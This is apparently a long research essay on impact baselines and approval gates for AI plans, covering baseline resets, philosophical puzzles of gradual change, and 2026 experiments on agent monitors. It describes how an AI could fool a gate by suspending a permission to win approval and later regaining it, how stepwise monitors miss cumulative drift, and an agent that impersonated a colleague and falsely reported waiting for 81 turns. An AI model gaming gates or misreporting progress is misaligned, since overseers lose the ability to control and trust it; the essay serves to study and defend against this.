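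With γ at 0.8, and ignoring the discount on later penalties, the penalty is 2 × (γ³ − γ⁷), or about 0.60, for the direct route, about 0.42 for the detour, and at most γ⁷, about 0.21, for the block. So the robot would choose to restrict itself, although it never wanted to go south. Armstrong stresses that the robot is restricting only what it could do, not anything it would have done.

These sums use the stepwise baseline, which Armstrong criticizes at the start of the post. The title names the inaction and starting-state baselines instead, and he extends the argument to them at the end. Both compare the real robot with one that has stayed where it started, 7 moves from the red button. The real robot is then penalized at every step for being closer than that, for a total of about 1.04 on the direct route. If it could ensure that it was never able to reach the red button in fewer than 7 moves,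 it would incur almost no penalty. Armstrong's criticism therefore applies to all three baselines.

One commenter agreed that the problem is general but thought an agent's willingness to limit itself can be good, since the agent may choose to gain one narrow ability instead of general power. That is true when the restriction lasts, but Armstrong's robot gives up an ability only while the penalty is being measured and regains it afterwards.

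The same trick could work at an approval gate that measures what the AI would be able to do. An AI could suspend one of its permissions, get a plan approved while its measured abilities are low, and regain the permission later. This would not work at a gate that measures the river's flow, because the flow after a plan doesn't depend on which options the AI has given up. The fault comes from measuring the AI's abilities, so it is not a reason to prefer a stepwise baseline to a fixed one.

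## When should the changed world become the new baseline?

A reviewer doesn't have to choose between a baseline that stays on one date for ever and one that moves forward with every plan. The reviewer can keep one baseline for a while and then replace it with a newer state of the world. This is *resetting the baseline*, and on the river it makes a large difference. Without a drought, a gate that caps the total reduction at 20% allows 11 plans and refuses the twelfth. If the reviewer then adopts the reduced river as the baseline, the gate allows 11 more. After *k* resets the total reduction can reach

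1 − 0.8ᵏ⁺¹

which is 36% after one reset, 49% after two and 67% after four. The stepwise baseline is the extreme case, with a reset every month.

### Reasons to reset

People adapt to changes, and an old baseline leaves out what they have built since. Suppose the AI's pumps have run for ten years, and farmers have planted orchards that depend on them. A plan to shut every pump would kill the orchards, but it counts as an improvement when measured from the starting state, because it brings the river back towards 100 units. Measured from the river of year ten, it is a very large change. Turner and colleagues relied on people adapting when they chose the stepwise baseline, but they had to assume that this happens continually. A reviewer who resets the baseline after ten years can check whether it has happened by looking at the orchards.

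The old state may also be arbitrary, because the starting date is usually the day somebody switched the AI on. If that was in a very wet year, with the river at 130 units, an ordinary year at 100 already counts as a 23% reduction, and a 20% cap rules out every plan. If it was in a drought, with the river at 70, the AI may take an ordinary river down to 56. The inaction baseline corrects for the weather, but only as well as somebody can estimate it, and a steady error in that estimate accumulates every month. Resetting the baseline to the river's measured level removes the error, but it also stops counting any loss the error was hiding.

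Finally, an old baseline counts the effects of past plans against new ones. Suppose the first 11 plans watered golf courses and the twelfth would supply a hospital. The gate blocks the hospital plan because of the water the golf courses took. If 20% is the most the fish can stand, blocking it is still right, even though it seems unfair, and the reviewer should take water back from the golf courses. If the 20% cap was arbitrary, the reviewer can raise it. Raising it to 36% has the same effect as one reset, except that the reviewer has to state the total explicitly.

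### Where does doing nothing begin?

An inaction baseline needs a starting point, and outside a laboratory it is hard to say where to put it. Rohin Shah and Krakovna ran into this problem in a comment exchange about what people mean by impact. Their example was a dangerous driver. Krakovna suggested comparing the outcome to one in which the driver never left the garage. A stepwise baseline would instead compare it to one in which the driver fell asleep at the wheel.

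Shah asked how to decide where a baseline should start. In reinforcement learning, the training method behind most of this research, an agent practises in episodes, each with a clear beginning. A human life has no such beginning, and Shah expected that AI researchers would eventually stop relying on episodes too. Shah also pointed out that if the baseline is a world where other drivers never set out, its roads are always empty, so you would constantly feel an impact from not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

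Shah suggested comparing what an agent does with what people expected it to do. Krakovna objected that this baseline is also an imagined world, that it requires a lot of information from people, and that a person may not have one definite expectation. Shah agreed that it would be hard to put into code and wondered whether any natural baseline exists. This baseline seems right as an account of what feels like an impact, but it has a serious fault for approving plans because it resets as people's expectations change. After 35 monthly cuts to the river, everybody expects the next one, so it measures as no impact.

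An AI that runs a water system for years has no episodes either. The installation date seems like a natural starting point, but when a new model replaces the old one, somebody has to decide whether the replacement counts as a new start.

### Restarting the baseline when a job is done

Under a rule in Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines, the designer uses an inaction baseline until the agent receives a reward for its task, then starts a new one from the state at that moment. In the vase example, the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the conveyor belt. The new baseline is a world in which the vase is off the belt and the agent does nothing more, so keeping the vase safe no longer counts as a deviation, but putting it back on the belt would.

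The new baseline keeps moving after the reset. Krakovna corrected a summary of the post that described the new baseline as the last rewarded state. A frozen snapshot of that state would be a starting-state baseline, which would bring back the incentive to interfere with other people's changes.

The rule has two conditions. The reward has to come only when the task is finished, because each reward for partial progress would trigger a reset. The designer also has to run inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end. Without these rollouts, an agent could sign the contract for a canal, collect a reward for something else, and get a new baseline in which the canal is already on its way.

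Krakovna's hybrid works well for a single large task with a clear end. On the river, though, each month's plan is a complete task. A town asks for water, the pumps are installed, and the baseline resets once the town is satisfied. The hybrid therefore approves all 35 plans, just as the stepwise baseline does. Each reset also covers the whole world, so a reward for delivering water also removes the harm to the fish from later comparisons.

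### What an arranged world shows about the people in it

A good reason to keep the old state is that it holds information about people's preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a house where Alice has been living. Alice tells it to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around it for some time, so she probably cares about it. The carpet gives no such evidence, because the room would look the same whether or not she minded people walking on it.

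Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. It considers possible sets of preferences θ and asks how likely the present state *s*₀ would be if Alice had acted on each of them:

*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = the sum of *p*(history | θ) over every history that ends in *s*₀

The robot then adopts the θ that makes the present most likely and weighs that θ against its instructions. In the model, Alice acts almost at random when the stakes are low and nearly always chooses well when they are high.

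Shah and colleagues compared this robot with two that received impact penalties, one for any change from the starting state and one based on relative reachability. All three avoided a vase in the middle of a room. The robot with the starting-state penalty immediately broke a toy train that was running around its track, to keep it in the same place. In another test, the train needed a new battery, but the instructions didn't mention this. Both penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robots that received them let the train stop. The robot that reasoned about Alice saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, and it put in the next one.

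The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. With either penalty, the robot avoided the vase. A baseline protects things even when nobody has had a reason to show that they value them.

This matters for resetting because the present state shows what people want only to the extent that they could have made it different. If the towns can't shut off the AI's pumps, a low river isn't evidence that they want it low, just as the distant vase wasn't evidence about Alice. A robot that studied the river after 35 plans and assumed people were responsible for its level would conclude that they like it low.

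How long people have lived in the changed world also matters. Suppose careless people have a 10% chance of breaking a hall vase each day, and careful people have a 1% chance. An intact vase after one day is only weak evidence that the people are careful. After 20 days, an intact vase is about seven times as likely with careful people as with careless ones, and after 60 days about 300 times as likely. The robot in the experiments also learned little when it assumed that Alice had acted only once or twice. So a changed world can become the new baseline, but only after people have lived in it for a while and been free to change it back.

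Shah and colleagues note, however, that their method would miss people's preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because nobody put it there. It might also miss a preference for the river's 100 units, which came from rain and hills. The 2019 experiments also took place in tiny worlds whose rules the robot already knew. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robot bodies, where an agent learned to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of it, but this is still far from inferring a town's wishes from the state of its river.

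### The self-torturer

The argument for resetting the baseline depends on acceptance being a sign that a change was all right. A puzzle in philosophy gives a reason to doubt this, even when the person accepting the change is well informed and not deceived.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0, which is off, to 1,000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he can try out different settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay there or move up by one, but he can never move down. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up.

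He seems to have a good reason to move up every week, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings far apart feel very different. If he keeps going, he will reach pain so bad that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

His preferences form a loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. So he can't rank the settings from best to worst. The loop would do less harm if he could turn the dial down, just as a similar loop would do less harm if a reviewer could revoke old plans.

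The man is like a very good reviewer with a stepwise baseline. He has perfect information about each step, he bears the consequences himself, and each week he prefers the change. If somebody reset his baseline to each new setting he accepted, he would lose the comparison with 0, the only one in which he can see the trouble.

### Was one of his steps a mistake?

Philosophers mostly agree that he should stop somewhere before the end. They disagree about whether any single step is wrong.

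On the orthodox view, at least one step must leave the self-torturer worse off. If every setting has a definite value to him and the last is worth less than the first, the value has to fall somewhere along the way. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy made a version of this argument, which Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) describe and criticise in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence of a small difference in pain, even if he can't feel it on any one occasion, and at some step the difference will outweigh the money.

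Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and that the puzzle arises even without hidden pain. If each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure, every choice is identical, so the orthodox view allows only two policies, always smoking and never smoking. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few and stop. An approval gate has the same problem when every plan carries a 1% chance of disaster. If the risk is worth taking once, a reviewer who looks only at the current plan will find it worth taking every time.

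Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Writing a book is one. Skipping any particular writing session would not stop you from finishing, and you would often rather do something else, but if you always did something else, you would never finish. So rationality requires you to write often enough, though not at any given moment, and it permits you to write now even when something else would be more rewarding. The self-torturer has a vague project of living without much pain, so he is permitted to refuse the money at some point, and he has to do so in time. He can be irrational over the whole series even though no single step was irrational.

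Two of their examples matter for approval gates. One is an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets the earlier steps each week, thinks his pain comes from an accident and has no reason to expect further offers. He seems reasonable at every step, even if he ends up in agony. A reviewer who assesses every plan afresh is in the same position.

The other is Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the dial's settings. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. Barry should accept, or at least may, even if a self-torturer in the same pain ought to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore hold that whether to accept depends on whether the offer is part of a series. If that is true, no stepwise gate can be right in both cases, however good its measure, because the present state and the proposed change are the same in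 each.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on vague projects, the Self-Torturer, and the sorites*, defends the orthodox view. In the paradox of the heap, removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, a few grains would also be a heap. Some removal must make the difference, even if nobody can tell which one or there is no fact about which. Elson thinks the self-torturer's belief that every step is worth $10,000 fails in the same way.

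Elson shows this with a precise model. Each setting adds 5 points' worth of money, and pain subtracts roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The self-torturer does best to stop at setting 10, where he is about 32 points ahead. At setting 15 his net gain is almost zero, and at 16 he is 19 points below zero. Real people have no such formula, so the turning point is blurred.

The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. If Elson is right, one of the approvals was a mistake, but the reviewer couldn't have identified it at the time. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, none of the approvals was a mistake. On either view, the man's acceptance of setting 500 is not evidence that it is acceptable.

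### Deciding in advance where to stop

Several philosophers advise the self-torturer to make a plan and keep to it. Michael Bratman argues that if the self-torturer planned to stop at setting 25 and now feels like going on, he should ask what will happen if he abandons the plan. He will probably continue to the last setting and regret it, so he should stop. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reach a similar result by holding that a rational person follows whatever way of deciding serves him best overall, even when a particular step would benefit him.

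Tenenbaum and Raffman object that stopping at 26 would also be fine. The self-torturer would get another payment and feel no more pain than at 25, and a rational person who passes 25 has no reason to think he will go on to 1,000. That seems right for an ideal person, but less so for an approval office, where staff change and an AI can submit a new request every month. Bratman's prediction of a slide is much more plausible there. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning reply and the vague-projects reply incomplete.

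The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other approaches. Robert Nozick suggested treating one step as standing for all of them, so that the self-torturer refuses the eleventh move because it represents moving up every week. Chrisoula Andreou thinks people also sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and that these judgements should count alongside preferences between pairs. A reviewer using Andreou's idea would ask whether each new state is acceptable, as well as whether it is better than the last.

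### Reviewers who never saw the old river

The self-torturer remembers what setting 0 was like. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a problem in which the original baseline is forgotten, now known as shifting baseline syndrome. He noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists measured losses from the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers, so the next generation started from the reduced stocks. Pauly later argued that this kind of forgetting may help explain why people accept other losses, such as the decline of wildlife.

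The same thing can happen quickly on the river. Suppose a new reviewer takes over every 12 months and treats the flow on the first day as normal. The first reviewer sees the river fall from 100 units to 78.5, a loss of 21.5%. The second sees it fall from 78.5 to 61.6, also a loss of 21.5%. The third is 11 months into the job when the 35th plan goes through, and has seen a loss of about 20%. By then the river has lost half its water, but no reviewer has seen a loss of more than 21.5%.

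Written records can prevent this kind of forgetting, but they don't help the self-torturer, who has all the facts and still prefers the next step. They also don't settle whether the new generation is wrong. People who have read about the old river may still prefer the orchards, and their acceptance deserves far more weight than that of people who don't know what they have lost.

### Preferences that the AI has helped to form

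A more troubling case is when the AI's own actions change what the reviewers want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person as having different preferences at different times and ask which of those preferences should be used to judge the AI. They define influence with an inaction baseline, under which the AI influences a person if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had always done nothing.

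In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and rates it −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing more at +100. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. So an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a believer. Bob fully approves of every step after the first, although he would have refused at the start.

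Judging by final preferences is worse, because the early objection no longer counts at all, so the AI can gain by converting Bob even in a single step. In a gentler example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant learns that she ends up happier when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her, so she eats badly and is truly satisfied.

Judging the AI by people's initial preferences looks safer, since it then gains nothing by persuading them to want something easier. If Bob isn't a believer when the AI starts, it leaves him alone. But if he is, it will keep him one, and if he comes to his senses by chance, it will push him back. Carroll and colleagues add that asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because by then he will say that he wants to stay as he is. This is an objection to resetting the baseline as well as to keeping it fixed.

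Following people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preference pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

These standards have rough counterparts among the baselines:

| Preferences that judge the AI | Similar baseline | Main weakness |
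|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the start | Starting state | Keeps people as they were, and can still make them unhappy |
| Those they have at each step | A reset at every step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | One reset, after everything has happened | Ignores everyone who objected on the way |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Inaction | Gives up any improvement the AI could have helped with |

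Carroll and colleagues also tried a rule that the AI may act only if every set of preferences a person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. That rule might allow good teaching and would certainly forbid Bob's conversion. But in Bob's case and others where the old and new selves disagree, it permits only inaction. They compared eight standards and concluded that each one either allows bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

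They also found that the same numbers fit a case where the influence looks good, such as the AI introducing Bob to something he learns to love. A reviewer therefore cannot use any formula to tell whether a town has grown to like its lower river or has merely given up complaining. Somebody has to find out how the change of mind came about and whether the AI stood to gain from it.

### Submitting the whole series as one plan

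A reviewer can avoid many of these problems by asking, before treating the changed world as the new baseline, whether the whole series of plans would have been approved if the AI had submitted it as a single plan. Regulators apply a similar idea when they forbid developers to split a project into small applications. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the same point about the self-torturer, who would never pick the last setting if he had to choose once among all of them.

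Together, the 35 plans take 50.7% of the river's flow, and a reviewer with any sensible limit would have refused them. But the reviewer also sees the combined benefits, so the test is more than a cap. A town that would have agreed to lose half its river in exchange for reliable water and a new industry can accept the result as the new baseline.

The answer depends on which reviewers are asked. Reviewers in month 35 are used to a low river and may say yes, whereas reviewers in month 1 would have said no. The later reviewers may have adapted in ways the AI encouraged, and the earlier ones knew nothing about the orchards. Requiring approval from both is safer, but it comes close to the demanding rule that often leaves only inaction. At the least, today's reviewers should see the old figures for the river beside the present ones before they answer.

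Somebody also has to decide which plans belong to the series. The AI's plans from last month clearly do. It is less clear whether to include plans by the model it replaced or by a second AI working for another town. Leaving out too many plans would hide cumulative drift, while including too many would hold the AI responsible for changes in the valley that it didn't cause.

A plan can pass as a whole even if some of its steps aren't worthwhile. In Elson's model, taking 15 steps leaves the self-torturer very slightly better off than taking none, so the package passes. But he would have been far better off stopping at 10, and each of the last five steps made him worse off. To find that out, the reviewer has to compare packages of different lengths. Comparing each package only with the one a single step shorter would bring back the original problem, so the reviewer also has to compare each package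 with the start.

Rejecting the combined plan doesn't show which individual plan is at fault. It also means rejecting the hospital's request, however small, unless the reviewer is willing to reopen the golf courses.

The test can also be unfair to slow change. Losing half a river over 35 years, with time to move intake pipes and plant other crops, is quite different from losing it in one summer, so the imagined single plan has to include the schedule. It should also include what the reviewers could have known. The AI may have proposed its later plans in response to a drought nobody foresaw, and a reviewer on the first day could not have approved or refused a plan for that.

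## What do experiments with AI agents show about step-by-step checks?

A reviewer needs a record of a series of plans to judge the series as a whole. The river example can't show how much that record helps in practice, because its numbers are invented. Several groups of researchers came closer in 2026 by running experiments with language-model agents. Some compared monitors that see one step at a time with monitors that keep a record of the run. Others had models edit the same document or extend the same program many times and measured the damage.

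### One step at a time, or a running record

*SafetyDrift* provides the most direct comparison. The researchers wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, communication and code debugging. An agent built on Claude Sonnet attempted each task about nine times in a simulated environment. This produced 357 traces (full lists of an agent's actions and their results), averaging 8.3 steps each.

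The monitor keeps three facts up to date as the agent works:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, from none up to credentials
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, from read-only access up to the network
- whether its latest action can be undone

Twelve fixed rules turn these facts into a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run is violated if the agent accesses sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network. The researchers used 285 of the traces to estimate, for each kind of task, how often a run at one level moves to another on the next step. The monitor uses these estimates to look up the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm if that chance is too high. In communication tasks, a run at the mild level had an 85% chance of reaching a violation within five steps. In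 system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

The researchers tested the monitor on the other 72 traces, of which 38 contained a violation. They compared it with a keyword rule and with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, acting as a judge.

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule, one step | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language-model judge, one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
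| Language-model judge, last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running record | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The monitor with the running record raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The 95% confidence interval for the share of violations caught is 83% to 99% for the monitor and 42% to 72% for the better judge, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few test traces.

The test's design is a bigger problem than its size. The rules that update the monitor's record also labelled about 85% of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. This gave the monitor an advantage over the judges, which did not have those rules. The rules also record that an agent sent an email but not what the email says. If an agent read customer records and then emailed a summary with no private data, the trace could still count as a leak, and a judge that correctly approved the email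 would be scored as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks.

The type of task also predicts most of the labels. All 100 communication runs contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. In a test set with the same mix of tasks, a monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling run would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). The monitor with the running record had the same scores. The record may still be useful for timing the alarm, but this test can't show that it helps tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

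The researchers also split the traces at random within each kind of task, so most test runs probably repeat a task from the training data. A fairer test would use new tasks and have people read the emails.

*SafetyDrift* also reports that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the model's design. The data and tool levels can rise but never fall, and from every level there is some chance of moving closer to a violation, so a long enough run has to end in one. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, so they may not run that long. But any record that only goes up has the same problem, because an agent that works for long enough will reach the limit however carefully it behaves.

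### Comparing each step with the original request

Showing the judge three steps instead of one raised its false alarms by more than its catches. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) also found that more history is not enough. It studied agents that stray from their task even though each step looks reasonable. For example, an agent told to fix one setting might go on to review the whole configuration.

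Their monitor starts from the user's instruction and works out what the agent may do, what goal it should pursue and what evidence it may rely on. A language model describes each step in these terms, and a fixed formula turns the description into a deviation *u*ₜ. The monitor then updates a score:

*s*ₜ = γ *s*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here γ sets how much of the earlier score carries over. If γ is below 1, old deviations fade, so the score is not a full running total. The monitor raises an alarm if a single deviation or the accumulated score gets too large. It measures deviations from the original request throughout the run, so the request is similar to a fixed baseline, although it describes what the user wanted and not a state of the world.

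He and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 248 runs of desktop, financial and medical-records tasks, averaging 7.9 steps each. In 81 of these, the agent strays from the task at a known point. With either of the two larger models reading the steps, the monitor's F1 score, which is high only if it catches most bad runs and raises few false alarms, was above 93% in every domain. With those models, it also raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the harmless runs. The monitor did better than the existing methods they adapted for comparison.

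Another 87 runs were harder to spot. In these, the agent appeared to be checking its work but left something undone, or carried on after the job was finished. Three judges, which saw one step, three steps and the complete record respectively, all scored near zero. The new monitor scored up to 98.4% on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a job is complete, but its median score across all domains and models was only 18.2%.

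This test also favours the new monitor, because the researchers built the straying runs to fit the three things it measures, while the rival methods were meant to find safety violations or broken rules. A smaller analysis in the same paper is more informative. The researchers tried nine measures of how odd a single step looks, on runs where an agent uses ordinary system tools for something the user never authorised. The best measure ranked a bad case above a harmless one about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When a language model scored the same runs for deviation from the task, and the researchers kept only each run's worst step, the figure rose to between 97% and 99%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing steps with the original request, even before any deviations are added up.

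Frontier models also struggle to judge a finished run without such a reference. According to *DriftNet* (2026), they reach an F1 of only 76.7% when classifying complete traces as safe or unsafe.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much models damage documents, compared with the originals, rather than testing monitors as those experiments do. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing tasks that undo each other. For example, one task might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and its partner would merge them again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. Each edit took place in a new session, so only the document carried over.

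The researchers ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, with 19 models. For each field they wrote a program that compares the content of two documents and ignores differences in format. In a recipe, for example, 0.2 kg of butter matches 200 g, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers the score a lot. The table shows the average percentage of content preserved for five of the models. The last two columns count serious failures, meaning single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

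| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a serious failure | Share of loss from serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |

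The 19 models lost about half the document on average. Results after the first round trip did not reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi K2.5 finished nearly 16 points ahead. In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell from about 73% after 20 edits to 59% after 100, and it was still falling, though more slowly.

In individual runs, most round trips did almost no damage and a few did a great deal. Laban and colleagues say explicitly that the models are not failing through many small errors. The averages, however, look like cumulative drift. After the first round trip, none of the top three models lost more than 5 points on average in any later one, so a reviewer who allowed 5 points each time would have passed them all and ended up with a document missing a fifth or more of its content.

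A stepwise gate can stop large single losses. If it refused every round trip that lost 10 points or more, the remaining losses over all 20 edits would total about 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 for GPT 5.4. This is a rough estimate, because refusing one edit would change the ones that follow. For these documents, a good measure applied at every step would catch most of the loss that a fixed baseline would catch.

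Damage to a document is hard to measure. When GPT 5.4 judged how similar two documents were, its ratings correlated only moderately with the specialised programs' scores, and no general-purpose measure explained more than a quarter of the variation in those scores. A round that destroyed a tenth of the content could therefore look acceptable to an ordinary reviewer. The programs also depend on each task having an exact inverse. In normal work the document is supposed to change, so a comparison with the original would count the requested edits as damage. In the experiments, a model that changed nothing would get a perfect score, so the researchers had to check that the models were attempting the edits.

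The results also depend heavily on the kind of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools. The researchers' own simple set of tools made the four models they tried slightly worse. Models are also improving quickly. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, and the models in the test are no longer the newest.

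### Code that gets harder to change

The models handled Python well in the document test because they only had to preserve it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program and then extend it repeatedly. It has 36 problems, each with 3 to 8 stages, for 196 stages in all. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic fixes. The agent starts each later stage with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it, and it never sees the tests.

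The researchers measured two kinds of decline. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity in very complex functions, and *verbosity* is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It added nearly identical code for seven options that one shared function would have handled.

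Erosion rose by about 0.026 per stage on average. A reviewer who allowed a rise of 0.05 each time would pass the average step, although seven such steps add up to 0.18. This is much more like the river example than the document test is, because the decline is gradual and mostly goes one way.

A reviewer with tests for new features would have rejected most of the work. The most successful model, GPT 5.5, passed all of those tests in only 28.1% of stages, and no model solved a complete problem. The pass rate on the detailed tests of new functions fell only from 62.7% to 57.7% over the runs, so those tests barely reflected the decline in the code. The pass rate on core features fell much more, from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost of each stage more than doubled. The accumulated mess in the code may have made the later work harder, but the later stages may also have been more difficult in themselves.

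Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with code by human developers, because the agents started with an empty folder and a comparison with that starting state would be useless. Average erosion was 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents. It rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects. The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step, but this comparison is less reliable because a step for the agents is a whole new feature, while a step for the humans is a single saved change, which may be tiny.

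A prompt that listed bad coding habits to avoid cut average erosion by between a third and more than half in the three models tested with it. But in most cases the code started out better and then declined at about the same rate as without the prompt. GPT 5.4 was the only model whose code improved over the run. Starting with less erosion therefore delays the problem, as a smaller first extraction would for the river.

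### Do errors add up, or arrive all at once?

If every step carries the same small, independent risk, as in the earlier example of a 1% chance of disaster in each plan, the chance of at least one failure grows steadily with the length of the run. *The Horizon Gap* treats this as a null model, a default assumption to test against, and finds that real agents depart from it. In one study it covers, runs by coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed. In another, failures clustered at a particular stage instead of spreading evenly across the run. The survey takes these results, together with the collapses in the Vending-Bench business simulation, as a sign that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly. Nobody can yet reliably predict what sets off a derailment.

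In the document experiment, GPT 5.4 had a serious failure in the first round trip of 13.9% of its runs. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs would have had a serious failure by the end, but only 55% did. The same calculation predicts 77% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the actual figure was 50%. Serious failures were therefore concentrated in some runs, probably because some kinds of document are much harder than others. An average error rate per step would have overstated the risk for easy documents and understated it for hard ones.

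In the code experiment, by contrast, quality usually declined a little at a time. *The Horizon Gap* says no general theory yet explains these different patterns, and a reviewer can't assume one pattern holds for every kind of work.

In a third pattern, one early mistake shapes everything after it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. That error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. When an agent or a tool did notice a problem, the response never removed the error.

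Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code is. The agent changes the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else and reports for the next 81 turns that it is still waiting. A reviewer who compared each of those turns with the one before would find no change, but a reviewer who compared them with the original task would see that the agent had made no progress and had renamed an account without permission.

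The controls that Wang and colleagues list as able to reach most of the failures include independent judges who read the unused evidence, task terms that stay fixed from the start, and rechecking the agent's beliefs against the world. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. However, a language model did the labelling, with high confidence in fewer than half of its records. The sample also contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often successful runs include an early mistake that is later corrected.

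### What today's agents ask people to approve

Products today mostly check one action at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the coding agent's earlier default, which required the user to approve every file change and shell command. Manual mode still works much like this, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most safety checks in commercial agents also examine one call at a time.

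These checks do use some history. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's documentation from March, which says the second model reviews the conversation and decides whether the next action matches what the user asked for. Like He and colleagues' monitor, it compares each action with a fixed request, which is different from adding up the changes so far. The only running count in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is of blocked actions. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Actions that passed don't count towards any limit.

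People are not a reliable substitute for that count. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a reviewer who stops noticing single dangerous steps is very unlikely to notice a gradual change.

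Users behave differently when Claude presents whole plans, and reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but the rejection rate suggests that people look more closely at a few large decisions than at hundreds of small ones.

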